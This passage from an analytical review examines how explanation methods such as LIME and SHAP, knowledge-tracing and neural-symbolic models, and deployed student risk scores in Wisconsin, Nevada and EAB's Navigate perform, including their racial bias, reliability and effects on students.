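Swamy, Radmehr and colleagues describe in *Evaluating the Explainers* how LIME makes slightly altered copies of the student's data, runs the model on them and fits a simple model to the results. The copies closest to the original count most. In the example, the model still predicts a 90% risk for a copy with nine or eleven missed assignments, but a 40% risk for a copy with three logins. LIME therefore puts all the weight on logins, while SHAP puts more on assignments.

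Both methods worked correctly, but SHAP measures what sets the student apart from the average, while LIME measures which small changes would alter the prediction. An adviser who reads "main reason: few logins" is unlikely to know which of these was measured. LIME's result also depends on how far the copies may differ from the student. If some copies had only two missed assignments, LIME would give assignments some weight too.

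Both methods also run the model on made-up student records. A common version of SHAP fills in the unknown inputs with random values from the data, which can produce a record of a student who never logged in but watched every video. The training data contains no such student, so the model may predict almost anything, yet that prediction counts towards the explanation.

### Different explanations of the same model

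Swamy and colleagues tested how much the choice of explanation method matters. They trained neural networks to predict who would pass each of five large online courses from EPFL, a Swiss university, using 42 weekly measures of student activity. They then explained the predictions for 100 students per course with five methods: LIME, two versions of SHAP, DiCE, and CEM. DiCE looks for the smallest change that would reverse a prediction, and CEM looks for what must stay absent for the prediction to hold.

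On a course in digital signal processing, the network reached a balanced accuracy of 93.9%. LIME put all the weight on a few features from the second half of the course, whereas CEM also identified what students did in the first week as important. The two versions of SHAP gave nearly the same results, as expected. The five lists of top five features overlapped somewhat, with 13 different features out of a possible 25.

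Across all five courses, the explanations grouped by method rather than by course. One method's explanations for a course on African cities and a course on microcontrollers tended to look more alike than two methods' explanations for the same course. If a college buys a dashboard with built-in explanations, those explanations may therefore reflect the vendor's choice of method more than the college's students.

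Swamy and colleagues checked which methods were right against the signal processing instructor's map of which weeks build on which. Week 5 builds on weeks 3 and 4, and all three methods gave some weight to activity in week 4 when explaining results in week 5. Week 9 builds on weeks 5 and 6, but LIME showed no sign of this and the other two showed little. However, the map describes the course material, and the network may not have used the earlier weeks in its predictions. If it didn't, an explanation that leaves them out would be accurate.

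A better check compares an explanation with the network itself. *Towards Responsible and Trustworthy Educational Data Mining* (Hooshyar, Kikas and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 attempt at this by Hooshyar and Yang. They extracted rules from trained networks and compared them with the output of four explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME. They found major inconsistencies and concluded that such explanations may not reflect how a network reaches its predictions. This is a serious warning, but extracted rules also simplify the network, so a disagreement between them and SHAP does not show whether the rules, SHAP or both are wrong. It would help to know how often each description reproduces the network's predictions for new students.

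Computing time also limits some of these methods. DiCE and CEM took about 30 minutes per student in Swamy and colleagues' experiments. At that speed, explaining the scores of 1,000 students would take one computer about three weeks.

### Equally accurate models that use different features

Even a perfect explanation describes only one model. Another model may be just as accurate but rely on different inputs, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. This happens easily when inputs contain overlapping information, because a model can use one in place of another.

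The 2025 study by Hooshyar, Kikas and their co-authors gives an example from Estonia. It followed 453 pupils from 33 schools. In third grade they took a web-based assessment of memory, attention, motivation and study strategies, and in seventh grade they sat the national mathematics test. The researchers trained seven kinds of model to predict which pupils would score above average on factual and procedural knowledge:

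| Model | AUC | Factors with the most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.53 | Words remembered in a memory task |
| List of if-then rules | 0.65 | Attention, memory, growth mindset |
| Random forest | 0.67 | Studying to avoid shame or punishment, asking for help |
| Logistic regression (kernel version) | 0.70 | Gender |
| Bayesian network | 0.70 | Attention, finding varied ways to sort pictures |
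| Neural network | 0.64 | Gender, picking out the important sentences in a text |
| Neural-symbolic network | 0.66 | What pupils learned during the assessment itself |

The researchers trained the models on 349 pupils, which left about 104 for the test. With so few test pupils, an AUC of 0.64 is hard to tell from one of 0.70, so six of the seven models were about equally good. However, the factors that appeared to matter in mathematics differed considerably from model to model.

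In the neural network, being a boy raised the predicted result. One boy scored low, but the network confidently placed him among the high performers. According to SHAP, his gender added 0.19 to the prediction, more than any other factor. A school that used this model to choose pupils for extra help would have passed him over. The list of if-then rules also used gender, in a rule that applied only to boys, but anyone could read that rule and object to it.

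Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers measured importance. They used SHAP for the neural network and a built-in measure for each of the other models, and Swamy's results show that changing the measure can change the ranking. Tiukhova and her co-authors also found that the top features differed between kinds of model, and their evidence is cleaner because they used SHAP throughout. A high rank for gender in one network therefore does not show that gender matters for learning mathematics.

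### Tests on a network's internal layers

SHAP and LIME only vary a network's inputs and measure how its outputs change. Cock, Saltini and colleagues (2024), in *Investigation of behavioral Differences*, looked at the stages in between. Their network used the order of students' clicks to predict which students needed help. It passed each student's record through a recurrent layer and then an attention layer. They tested whether each of the 16 numbers that came out of a layer differed between two groups of students by more than chance. They compared students at the same level of understanding, so that a difference could not simply mean that one group knew more.

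They ran the test on two learning environments:

- A chemistry simulation, which 254 vocational students used in a multilingual European country. About 30% came from the smaller language region.
- A tug-of-war game in which players work out how strong the characters are, with 1,746 middle-school pupils from two countries. About 27% came from the smaller group.

In the chemistry simulation, students from the two language regions behaved somewhat differently. Among those who understood the topic, seven click patterns were more common in the smaller region and one was more common in the larger. But the network predicted about equally well for both regions, and its layers hardly distinguished them. In the recurrent layer, none of the 16 numbers differed between regions among students who understood, and only one did among those who needed help.

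The network trained on the game's data was biased. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed students and false alarms, differed between the countries by more than 0.1, although the AUC was almost the same. Its layers separated students by country better than by whether they understood. Cock and colleagues conclude that the smaller group's size was not the main cause, since that group made up a similar share of both datasets. They attribute the bias to a lack of clear examples of the relevant behaviours.

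The chemistry result does not rule out that the network held information about language region, because the test could have missed it. The same test found no difference between students who understood and students who needed help in any of the 16 numbers in either layer, in either region. The network was built to tell those students apart, so if it did this at all well, the information must have been there, perhaps spread across several numbers, and the test missed it.

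A difference inside a layer also does not prove that the prediction depends on it. The second network in Dang and her co-authors' adversarial training was a kind of probe, a small model trained to read information from a hidden state. Most of the gaps between groups remained even when this network could no longer read that information. Removing a component and checking whether the predictions change, as the team did with AKT's difficulty values, gives stronger evidence.

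### When estimated mastery falls after a correct answer

Another way to check a model is to follow its estimates from answer to answer, which requires no access to its internals. A correct answer can lower a DKT estimate, but it always raises a BKT estimate as long as students who know the skill are more likely to answer correctly than those who do not.

The cause lies in how a recurrent network updates itself. Every answer rewrites the whole hidden state, and nothing in the equations forces the prediction for a skill to rise after a correct answer. A network with a single number as its hidden state is enough to show this:

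h(t) = tanh(a + 0.2·h(t−1))

prediction = σ(2·h(t))

Suppose a is 1.5 after a correct answer to a hard question and 0.3 after a correct answer to an easy one. A student starts with h at 0 and gets a hard question right, which raises h to 0.91 and the prediction to 86%. The student then gets an easy question right. This answer adds a positive amount, but the network keeps only a fifth of the old state, so h falls to 0.45 and the prediction falls to 71%.

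Wang and others used finite-state automata, which are simple step-by-step machines, to trace such swings to the structure of the model, according to Hooshyar and colleagues' 2026 paper on Responsible-DKT. An earlier remedy, DKT+, adds penalties during training to discourage the swings. The data may also contribute. If a tutor follows each correct answer with a harder question, a fall in the predicted chance of success is reasonable, but it will not seem reasonable to a student watching a mastery bar shrink.

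Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, measured how often a model's estimate moves the wrong way. Their inconsistency rate is the share of updates that go down when the answer was right or up when it was wrong. A model that moved at random would score about 50%. They also measured volatility, the average size of the change between attempts at the same skill. The Responsible-DKT paper used both measures on a smaller dataset, with student histories of different lengths:

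| Data | Model | Inconsistency | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments, 724 test students | DKT | 41% | 0.11 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 50% | 0.12 |
| | Llama 3 8B, trained further on student data | 45% | 0.29 |
| Opiq (Estonia), 30 test students | DKT | 44–46% | 0.13–0.14, or 0.12 for the shortest histories |
| | Responsible-DKT | 36–41% | 0.17–0.18 |

Llama 3 8B is a small language model from 2024. Without further training, the direction of its updates was no more accurate than chance. After 198 hours of extra training on two powerful graphics processors, it still performed worse than DKT, which trained in under a minute. Llama received question numbers and skill names but not the text of the questions, so it could make little use of the mathematics it had learned. The result is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

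DKT's own figure of 41% is more surprising. It is only nine points better than chance, yet the 2025 paper describes DKT's updates as stable and directionally correct. The paper also shows one student's estimates over 45 steps, with nine errors for DKT and 19 for the further-trained Llama. Nine errors in 45 steps is 20%, about half DKT's average rate, so this example makes DKT look more accurate than it usually is.

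The inconsistency rate may be part of the problem. Raising the estimate after a wrong answer can be reasonable, because students also learn from their mistakes. In BKT with the parameters used earlier, but with initial knowledge of only 0.05, one wrong answer raises the estimate to 0.11 because the method assumes that every attempt teaches something. The inconsistency rate would count this as an error. The two papers also differ over timing. The 2026 paper compares a change in the estimate with the "subsequent response", which would test whether the model predicted an answer rather than how its estimate changed after one.

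A low rate is also easy to achieve. A program that adds five points after each right answer and subtracts five after each wrong one would have a rate close to zero, even though it does not account for difficulty or forgetting. The rate can reveal strange behaviour, but it is a poor target for developers to optimise.

### Building teachers' rules into a network

Neural-symbolic models combine a neural network with written rules, which are meant to steer the network away from shortcuts and make part of its reasoning readable. Hooshyar, Azevedo and Yang (2024), in *Augmenting Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Educational Knowledge*, tried this with 427 players of AutoThinking, a game that teaches computational thinking by having players program a mouse to reach cheese and avoid its pursuers. The models predicted whether a player's final score would be high or low.

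First they trained ordinary networks. In the training data, a high score had a correlation of 0.89 with the number of small cheeses a player collected and 0.16 with the use of loops. LIME ranked small cheese as the main support for the network's predictions and gave loops no weight. The network predicted a high score with complete confidence for three low scorers who had each collected more than 60 small cheeses. Adding artificial examples of low scorers did not help, and SMOTE, a common method of doing so, raised the correlation between small cheese and a high score to 0.94.

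They then wrote down what should matter:

- The final score depends on concepts and skills.
- Concepts depend on the use of conditionals and loops.
- Skills depend on debugging, simulation and functions.

Their method, KBANN, turns these rules into the starting structure of a network. It creates one unit for concepts and another for skills, with strong connections where a rule has a link and near-zero ones elsewhere. Ordinary training then adjusts all the connections, and the software translates the resulting weights back into rules.

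The neural-symbolic network was 84.7% accurate and the ordinary one 83.5%. These percentages fit a test set of 85 players, or 72 correct predictions against 71. The one extra player predicted correctly was a low scorer, the kind a teacher would most want to find, but a difference of one player is no basis for preferring one method to the other.

The evidence that the ordinary network relied on cheese also comes from LIME, which Hooshyar and Yang found unreliable. In the three examples, LIME gave the largest weight to collisions with walls, and that weight counted against the prediction. Given the correlation, the network probably did rely on small cheese. A simple test would be to change a player's cheese count and see whether the prediction changed.

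Responsible-DKT applies the same idea to knowledge tracing. Its rules are simpler: two correct answers in a row on a skill or exercise count as evidence of mastery, and three wrong answers count as evidence against it. In outline, the prediction is

σ(recurrent part + history part + w₁·mastered + w₂·not mastered)

where the history part averages the student's earlier work on the same skill or exercise. The model learns the weights w₁ and w₂ from the data, so a teacher can see how much each rule counts. Suppose the first two parts add up to 0.4, which gives a prediction of 60%. If three wrong answers switch on the second rule and w₂ is −1, the prediction falls to 35%, and the reason for the fall is plain.

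Hooshyar and colleagues tested the model on sixth-grade mathematics data from Opiq, an Estonian learning platform. With all the training data and full histories, its AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.80 for DKT and 0.78 for the same design without rules. The dataset had only 167 students, but the gain appeared with every history length and every amount of training data they tried.

It is less clear that the teachers' rules produced the gain. The version without rules seems to have lacked the history part as well, and the paper's analysis found that this part was the most active of the three added components. The history part summarizes earlier work on the same exercise, so it could improve predictions without drawing on a theory of teaching. To separate the effect of the rules from that of the history, the researchers would have to remove the mastery rules and keep the history.

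The lower inconsistency rate is partly built into the model, because a rule that raises predictions after correct answers and lowers them after wrong ones reduces inconsistency. Much of the model is also hard to interpret. For the published diagram of one prediction, the researchers cut each 16-number description of a skill or exercise to a single number, removed one of the two recurrent layers and simplified the rules. The full calculation can be inspected in principle, but a teacher could not follow it.

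### How neural-symbolic models can take shortcuts

Written rules do not guarantee that a network uses them as intended. The rules that Hooshyar, Azevedo and Yang extracted from their game model show how it can get around them. It predicts a high score when

2.42·(head 2 + head 3) + 0.83·concepts + 2.00·skills + 1.77·head 1 > 4.64

The three heads are extra units that KBANN added for whatever the written rules did not cover. If heads 2 and 3 are both fully active, they contribute 4.83, enough for a high score without any sign of concepts or skills. Big cheese has the largest positive weight of any input in both heads, so the model could still rely on cheese outside the rules.

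Small cheeses may also distort the rules extracted from the model. The units for concepts and skills both give some weight to small cheeses, and the paper does not state the scale of the inputs. If the inputs are raw counts, the average player's 63 small cheeses would push both units past their thresholds, even with no loops or debugging steps. The researchers took the extracted rules as proof that the model respected the educational knowledge they had given it. A strength of the method is that anyone can check this claim using the published weights.

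A model takes a "reasoning shortcut" when it follows its rules and gets the right answers, but its internal concepts don't match their labels. Suppose that, under the model's rule, students pass if they know fractions and can read word problems. A network that learns only from who passed could end up with a "fractions" unit that tracks reading and a "reading" unit that tracks fractions. Its predictions would be the same as if the labels were right, but a teacher who acted on the units would give weak readers more fractions practice. Researchers can catch this by testing some students separately on fractions and reading and comparing the results with the units' outputs.

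Whoever writes the rules also decides in advance what counts as a cause. *Augmenting deep neural networks with symbolic knowledge* (2023), an earlier version of the game study, states that small cheese has no causal relationship with the final score. But it also explains that a player who uses only arrows can collect a lot of cheese and so get a high score. Cheese therefore appears to produce the score, even though it is a poor sign of computational thinking. The fault is in treating the score as a measure of that thinking, and no rule inside the network can correct this.

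The same reasoning applies to gender in the Estonian study. The inserted rules linked results to motivation, cognition, metacognition and learned knowledge, but not to gender. The neural-symbolic model emphasised these four factors largely because of how the researchers built it. Leaving gender out may well be the right choice for a school, but the model's emphasis on other factors does not show that gender is irrelevant.

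Danial Hooshyar is the first author of the game study, the Estonian study, the Responsible-DKT paper and the comparison with SHAP and LIME. Other groups have built neural-symbolic models of students, but this evidence against ordinary networks comes mainly from people who develop neural-symbolic models as the alternative. The three model comparisons used between 167 and 453 students each. A more convincing test would have an outside group plant a known shortcut, such as a harsh marker in one section, in a larger dataset and check which models avoid it and which explanations reveal it.

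## What happened in schools and colleges that used risk scores

Most of the models described so far ran on old records and did not affect any student's schooling. In Wisconsin, however, counsellors used a model's scores for about a decade. The state's Department of Public Instruction launched its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012 to raise graduation rates and narrow the gap between groups, which was one of the widest in the United States. In 2019–20, over 94% of White students in Wisconsin graduated from high school on time, compared with 75% of Black students.

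### Wisconsin's red, yellow and green labels

DEWS estimated each middle school student's chance of graduating within four years of starting high school. The department gave its data and models to outside researchers, and *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) lists more than 40 inputs. Some described the student: state test scores, attendance, suspensions, changes of school, disability, gender, race, and whether the family's income was low enough for free or reduced-price lunch. Others described the student's year group, such as its average test scores and the percentage who were not White.

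Twice a year, schools received a list of their students with a colour next to each name. Black students from Wisconsin describe the lists in *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), published by The Markup, a non-profit news outlet that investigates technology. They did not learn that the system existed until the second half of their junior year, the third of four years of high school.

The colour depended on the score, from 0 to 100, and a margin of error of about 3 points for most students. The graduation rates below come from roughly 215,000 eighth-graders:

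| Label | Rule | Share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (red) | Score plus margin is below 78.5 | 11% | Just under 70% |
| Moderate risk (yellow) | 78.5 lies within the margin | 6% | 83% |
| Low risk (green) | Score minus margin is above 78.5 | 83% | Nearly 97% |

These figures imply that only about half of the students who did not graduate on time had a red label. More than a third had a green one, because the green group was so large.

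### What the state told schools

The department's online guide, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, lists attendance, suspensions and expulsions, changes of school and test results as inputs. It says the score also used the student's school and "a combination of student demographic attributes", so that the model compared each student with similar ones. A counsellor who read this would not learn that the attributes included race and lunch status.

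The dashboard also rated each student's risk separately for attendance, behaviour, mobility and test results. Three of these four ratings came from fixed rules and did not explain the overall label, although they looked as if they did. Missing more than 20 days of school, for example, meant high risk for attendance, whether or not attendance had much effect on that student's score. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction nevertheless advised schools to use the ratings as explanations. If a student had a high overall risk and low attendance, it said, the school could choose a programme to improve attendance. A student whose score was low mainly because of demographics or the school might have had a red label but no high rating in any of the four areas.

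The guide's explanation of the score was also wrong in practice. Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores consistently understated students' chances of graduating on time. According to the guide, a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar earlier students had graduated on time. But about 80% of non-White students with a score near 60 graduated on time, as did about 80% of White students with a score of about 35. A school that took the 35 literally would have thought the student would probably not graduate on time.

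The department recommended that schools look first at students labelled red, and it organised training. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it did not prescribe how schools should act on a score, and nobody systematically recorded what help students received because of their scores.

### How a system can be accurate and usually wrong

In April 2023, The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* reported that DEWS was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. Perdomo and his colleagues, using data from the same system, called its predictions accurate, and both descriptions can be true.

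In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 students will not graduate on time. A system flags 200 students, and 52 of them do not graduate on time. The other 148 do, so 74% of the flags are wrong. But 26% of the flagged students do not graduate on time, compared with 48 of the 800 unflagged students, or 6%. Flagged students are more than four times as likely to graduate late or not at all, which helps a counsellor decide whom to see first. The counsellor would still be wrong to tell any one of the 200 that they are unlikely to graduate on time.

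Researchers who call DEWS accurate mean that it ranked students well. Its AUC, which measures that ranking, was 0.80, though an earlier study by its designer had estimated 0.86. The invented system's plain accuracy, the share of students it classified correctly, was 80.4%, lower than the 90% that a program that flagged nobody would get.

The disagreement about race is harder to resolve. The Markup obtained a 2021 internal analysis in which the department found that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for White students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. The department had not told schools about it. Yet Perdomo and his co-authors found that the scores were closer to the truth for non-White students than for White ones, and that a school working down the list would tend to reach White students before non-White students with the same real risk.

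Part of the difficulty is that "false alarm rate" can mean the share of flags that are wrong or the share of graduates who were flagged. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 invented students are Black:

| | Black students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 100 | 900 |
| Did not graduate on time | 25 | 75 |
| Flagged | 50 | 150 |
| Flagged and did not graduate | 20 | 32 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 60% | 79% |
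| Share of graduates who were flagged | 40% | 14% |

A flag on a Black student is more likely to be right than a flag on a White student, but Black students who will graduate are almost three times as likely to be flagged as White students who will graduate. The department's 42-point gap was probably in how often future graduates were flagged, rather than in how often flags were wrong, because in Wisconsin non-White students graduated less often than White students with the same score.

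If a red label brings useful help, the main injustice is that some non-White students wait for it behind White students who need it no more. If a red label mostly lowers teachers' expectations, the main injustice is that so many Black students who were going to graduate were given one. Students told The Markup that they found the labels stigmatising.

### Did a red label help students graduate?

Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect of the labels with a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just either side of a cut-off. A student whose score plus margin comes to 78.4 gets a red label and one at 78.6 gets a yellow label, although the two are practically identical. If red labels lead to help that works, students just below the line should graduate more often than those just above it:

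effect of a red label = graduation rate just below 78.5 − graduation rate just above 78.5

The researchers fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side of the cut-off and measured the gap between the lines there. They used data on 1,888 students within one point of the cut-off, all from districts that looked at the scores at least once a year. They estimated that the red label raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). For a yellow label instead of a green one, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

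A gain of five points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The data are therefore compatible with a substantial benefit, no benefit or slight harm. The estimate also depended on which students the researchers included. It rose to 5.7 points when they included only students within half a point of the cut-off and fell to 2.4 when they included those within two points.

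This design could miss some of the system's benefit, because schools saw the scores as well as the colours, and a counsellor who treated scores of 78.4 and 78.6 alike might have helped both students. Perdomo and his co-authors therefore tested whether adding the old DEWS scores and labels to a new model improved its predictions of who had graduated. If staff had acted on the scores effectively, the predictions should have improved. The AUC was 0.863 with the scores and labels and 0.862 without them. But the test works only if similar students got somewhat different scores by chance, and the researchers were not sure this had happened often enough.

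A correctly flagged student who succeeds because of help also looks like a false alarm, as happened with the phone calls in the earlier example. This could explain only a small part of Wisconsin's false alarms. If the red label did raise the red group's graduation rate by five percentage points, about 65% of the group would have graduated without it, compared with the 70% who actually did.

Randomised trials of other early warning systems have been no more decisive. Perdomo et al. describe a US Department of Education trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 students. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in the schools with an early warning system, but suspensions and the share of students with low grade averages had not changed.

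### Choosing schools instead of students

Wisconsin's schools differ so much from one another that knowing a student's school and district already gives a good idea of the student's chances. Perdomo and colleagues trained two new models on about 160,000 eighth-graders and tested them on 40,000 others. One model had every input. The other had only facts about schools and districts, including census figures and spending per pupil. The researchers then compared the 11% of students whom each model rated most at risk:

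| | All inputs | School and district facts only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Boys | 63% | 52.5% |
| Attendance rate | 88% | 91% |
| Average test scores, in standard deviations below the state average | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The individual information improved the predictions: the reported gain implies an AUC of about 0.89 with all inputs and 0.80 without the individual ones. Perdomo and his co-authors argue that this difference hardly matters for deciding where to send help. If a programme raised the graduation chances of anyone not already almost certain to graduate by five percentage points, giving it to either group of 110 students in a cohort of 1,000 would produce 5.5 extra graduates.

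That conclusion depends on the help working equally well for both groups. If the programme instead helped one in eight of the students who would otherwise fail to graduate, it would produce 5.4 extra graduates in the first group and 4.4 in the second, because the first group has more students who would otherwise fail. The researchers suggest that the second group might respond better, since its attendance and test scores are closer to what graduation requires. Without records of who received which help, nobody can tell which assumption is closer to the truth in Wisconsin.

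Choosing by school also misses struggling students in strong schools. About 10% of the test students were outside the school-based group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. But some kinds of help, such as smaller classes, can only go to whole schools. Five of more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of the state's students who left without a diploma. Perdomo and his co-authors warn that the result may not hold in places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

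The more troubling finding for a teacher is that, in the full model, most students at the same school had nearly the same predicted chance of graduating. Much of the information in a coloured label next to a student's name may therefore be about the school rather than the student, and the teacher already has that information.

Deleting race from such a model would not remove all information about race. The researchers could predict whether a student was White from school and district data alone with an error rate of 17%, compared with 25% for always guessing the more common answer.

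Better predictions may also be the wrong thing to spend money on. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), which uses Wisconsin as an example, shows mathematically that an agency usually gains more from being able to screen more people than from a more accurate model. The exceptions are cases where the model explains almost none or almost all of the differences in outcomes.

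### The state withdraws the scores

The uncertain effect on graduation was a legal problem as well as an educational one. *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, by García Mathewson (September 2023), described the legal argument of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. American governments may consider race in treating people differently only if doing so is narrowly tailored to a compelling public purpose. Even if preventing dropout is such a purpose, it is hard to justify a system on those grounds if the system does not prevent dropout. The department told García Mathewson that it was studying its early warning systems and considering changes.

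A few weeks later, on 12 October 2023, schools lost access to DEWS and to a companion system that predicted readiness for college and careers. In a letter to districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction called this a pause to explore tools that would meet schools' current needs, and did not mention race or false alarms. In August 2026, the department's website still listed the scores as unavailable and the future of both systems as under evaluation.

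### Navigate, an advising product that used race

Two years before its Wisconsin story, The Markup investigated Navigate, advising software that EAB sold to more than 500 American universities and colleges. EAB trained a separate model for each institution on the records of its past students. The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021) reports that, according to documents from four large public universities, the models used race as an input, in some cases as a "high impact predictor", one of the variables with the most influence on the scores. The software rated Black students as high risk at up to four times the rate of White students.

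According to *Texas A&M Drops "Race" from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021), EAB's software first showed advisers whether a student had a high, moderate or low risk of dropping out within their chosen major. A feature called Major Explorer then showed how the risk might fall if the student switched to another subject. Staff rarely learned how EAB calculated the scores, and administrators at several universities, including Texas A&M, did not know that race was an input.

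Major Explorer could lead advisers to treat a correlation as a reason to recommend a different major. Suppose that 40% of past physics students with a certain record dropped out, compared with 20% of sociology students with the same record. The physics students may have had less money or taken a harshly marked first-year course, so a student who moves to sociology will not necessarily halve her risk. If being Black also raises a student's risk score, a Black student may be advised to switch when a White student with identical grades is not. Experts who spoke to The Markup expected the feature to push Black students out of science and mathematics, but the investigation did not measure how many students changed subject because of it.

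EAB replied that universities decided which variables to include. Ed Venit, an EAB executive, said the option to include race was meant to highlight disparities and prod institutions into acting on them. This is a version of the moral argument for including race, but it is hard to see how the scores could have that effect on administrators who did not know the model used race.

The universities responded differently. Texas A&M took the scores off advisers' dashboards and asked EAB for models that did not use race. The University of Massachusetts Amherst appeared to have hidden the scores from some users, but a professor there could still see them. The University of Houston changed nothing. Iris Palmer, an adviser at the think tank New America, doubted that removing race would solve the problem, because other inputs can act as proxies for it.

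The documents show that the models used race, but not how much it mattered for any particular student. "High impact" describes a variable's influence across a whole model. A Black student who was failing every course might have been labeled high risk whatever her race, while race might have determined the label for another with average grades. Checking this would require access to the model, to run each student's record again with only the race changed.

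### Nevada's score for school funding

Nevada uses a risk score to decide how much money schools receive. The state used to identify at-risk students by family income, but it now uses the GRAD score, a number between 50 and 150 from the software company Infinite Campus that estimates how likely a student is to graduate on time. Education Week's *A State Uses AI to Determine School Funding* (2024) reports that the score has 75 inputs, including test scores, household size, behaviour and how often students and parents log in to the school's online platform. Logins are a likely shortcut, because they may depend on a family's internet access or English as much as on its interest in school.

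Each October, the students in the lowest fifth of scores statewide count as at risk. In the 2025 fiscal year, districts received an extra $3,294 for each of these students who didn't already qualify for special education funding or the higher payment for English learners. The number of students counted as at risk fell from 288,000 in 2023 to about 63,000 in 2024, according to the Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*. At-risk funding for Washoe County's schools fell from $15 million to $10 million.

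Supporters say the smaller number lets the state spend more on each student who really needs help. Tanner, Krausen and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*, a report for the state's school funding commission. Of the students labeled at-risk, 60% scored at the lowest level in English, compared with 26% of the others. The label also covered 54% of students in foster care. It applied to 46% of Black students, 23% of Hispanic students and 9% of White students.

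These comparisons show that the score picks out students with difficulties such as low test scores, but a simple count of low test scores would do that too. The report assumes, without support from these comparisons, that the score predicts graduation when it calls the score more precise than income or foster care status. Nevada has removed race and gender from the inputs, but readers cannot tell from the racial breakdown what difference that made without knowing the dates and the weights.

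Tanner and colleagues also found that many of the students counted as at risk changed between 2022–23 and 2023–24, although the total stayed fairly stable. Most of the change came from students whose scores moved out of the lowest fifth. A school that gets a student to attend more often may therefore lose the money that paid for the help. Because the state defines risk as the lowest fifth, the share of students at risk would stay the same even if every student in Nevada became more likely to graduate.

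Infinite Campus denies that its algorithm is secret and points out that district officials can see students' scores in real time. The list of inputs is public, but their weights are not. The Nevada Independent reports that the cut-off for funding is a score of 72. If a student's score falls from 73 to 71 in September, the school qualifies for extra money, but the principal cannot tell whether the cause was absences, a change of address or a parent who stopped logging in.

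## What teachers and advisers notice in studies

A principal in Nevada cannot tell why a student's score fell, but a teacher who knows the student may still notice that it is wrong. Researchers have tested how well educators catch such mistakes by asking them to judge students, explanations and automated advice. Most of the experiments are small, and few used risk scores.

### Confident errors

A predicted risk of 55% is close to a coin toss, and a teacher who sees that number has a reason to look further. A predicted risk of 5% gives no such reason. If the student then fails, the model has made a confident error, which researchers also call an "unknown unknown". Roberta Galici, Tanja Käser, Gianni Fenu and Mirko Marras studied these errors in two papers from 2023, both of which form part of a thesis by Galici (2024), *Characterizing Algorithmic Performance in Machine Learning for Education*.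 They measured confidence by how far the predicted probability of failing, p, lies from an even chance:

confidence = |p − 0.5|

An error counted as confident if the model had put the risk of failing below 25% for a student who failed, or above 75% for one who passed.

Galici gives the example of a mathematics course in which most past students already knew much of the material. They spent little time on the videos and passed, so the model learned to associate little video time with passing. A new student with weak preparation also spends little time on the videos, because he is struggling. The model predicts that he will pass, nobody offers him help, and he fails. An explanation of the prediction might have helped, since a teacher could find it odd that spending less time on the videos lowered the predicted risk. But a busy teacher is unlikely to open the explanation for a student who is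 predicted to pass.

The researchers looked for confident errors in six courses at a European university. Three were open online courses, and three were "flipped" courses, in which students watch videos at home and work on problems in class. Confident errors were more common in the flipped courses. A neural network also made more of them than a random forest of similar accuracy, whose predictions stayed closer to 50%. A school therefore cannot tell from accuracy alone how many confident errors a model will make. Even a low rate can affect many students in the largest courses. In one online course with 15,394 students, 2% is more than 300 people.

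The researchers used 45 measures of behaviour, along with gender and origin, to try to explain which students the models misjudged. In one course these explained very little, and Galici concludes that training a second model to catch the first one's confident errors, and so warn teachers about them, would not work. This is unsurprising, because a pattern in the logs that exposed the errors would also have helped the first model avoid them.

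They then asked 112 education researchers, 6.5% of those they had emailed, to imagine a dashboard with such warnings. Before reading about the warnings, 73% disagreed that they would trust the model's predictions in their classroom. Afterwards, 79% disagreed that they would trust the predictions less. Galici interprets this as an increase in trust, but people whose trust had not changed would also have disagreed. 82% said they would feel more assisted, which is a clearer result. The survey did not test whether warnings would help anyone find a misjudged student.

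### Lecturers and a model judging the same students

In the other study, 60 university lecturers, recruited online, each predicted whether each of six students would pass a linear algebra course that 40% of students had failed. For each student, the lecturers saw weekly charts of time spent online, videos watched ahead of schedule, pauses and quiz results, with curves for the average passing and failing student. They also rated their confidence and gave their reasons.

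The researchers had chosen the students according to how well the model had judged them:

| Student's result | Model's prediction | Lecturers who judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | Right, confident | 58% |
| Passed | Wrong, unsure | Varied widely; 8% for one student |
| Passed | Wrong, confident | 56–83%, depending on the student |
| Failed | Right, confident | 79% |
| Failed | Wrong, unsure | 60% |
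| Failed | Wrong, confident | 40% |

Most lecturers recognised the passing students whom the model had confidently predicted would fail, so their judgement could have prevented many false alarms. They did worst on the failing students whom the model had confidently marked as safe, judging them correctly only 40% of the time. That figure comes from only four students. Every lecturer who saw one particular student in this group was wrong, and lecturers were right about the other three about half the time. Those who were wrong about these students were about as confident as those who were right.

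The lecturers' charts came from the same activity logs as the model's inputs, which probably explains much of this. A student whose logs look like a passing student's can mislead a person as easily as a model. One lecturer expected a pass from the student whom everyone misjudged, because the student seemed to be working hard towards the end. Another pointed out that this student was above average on three of the four charts.

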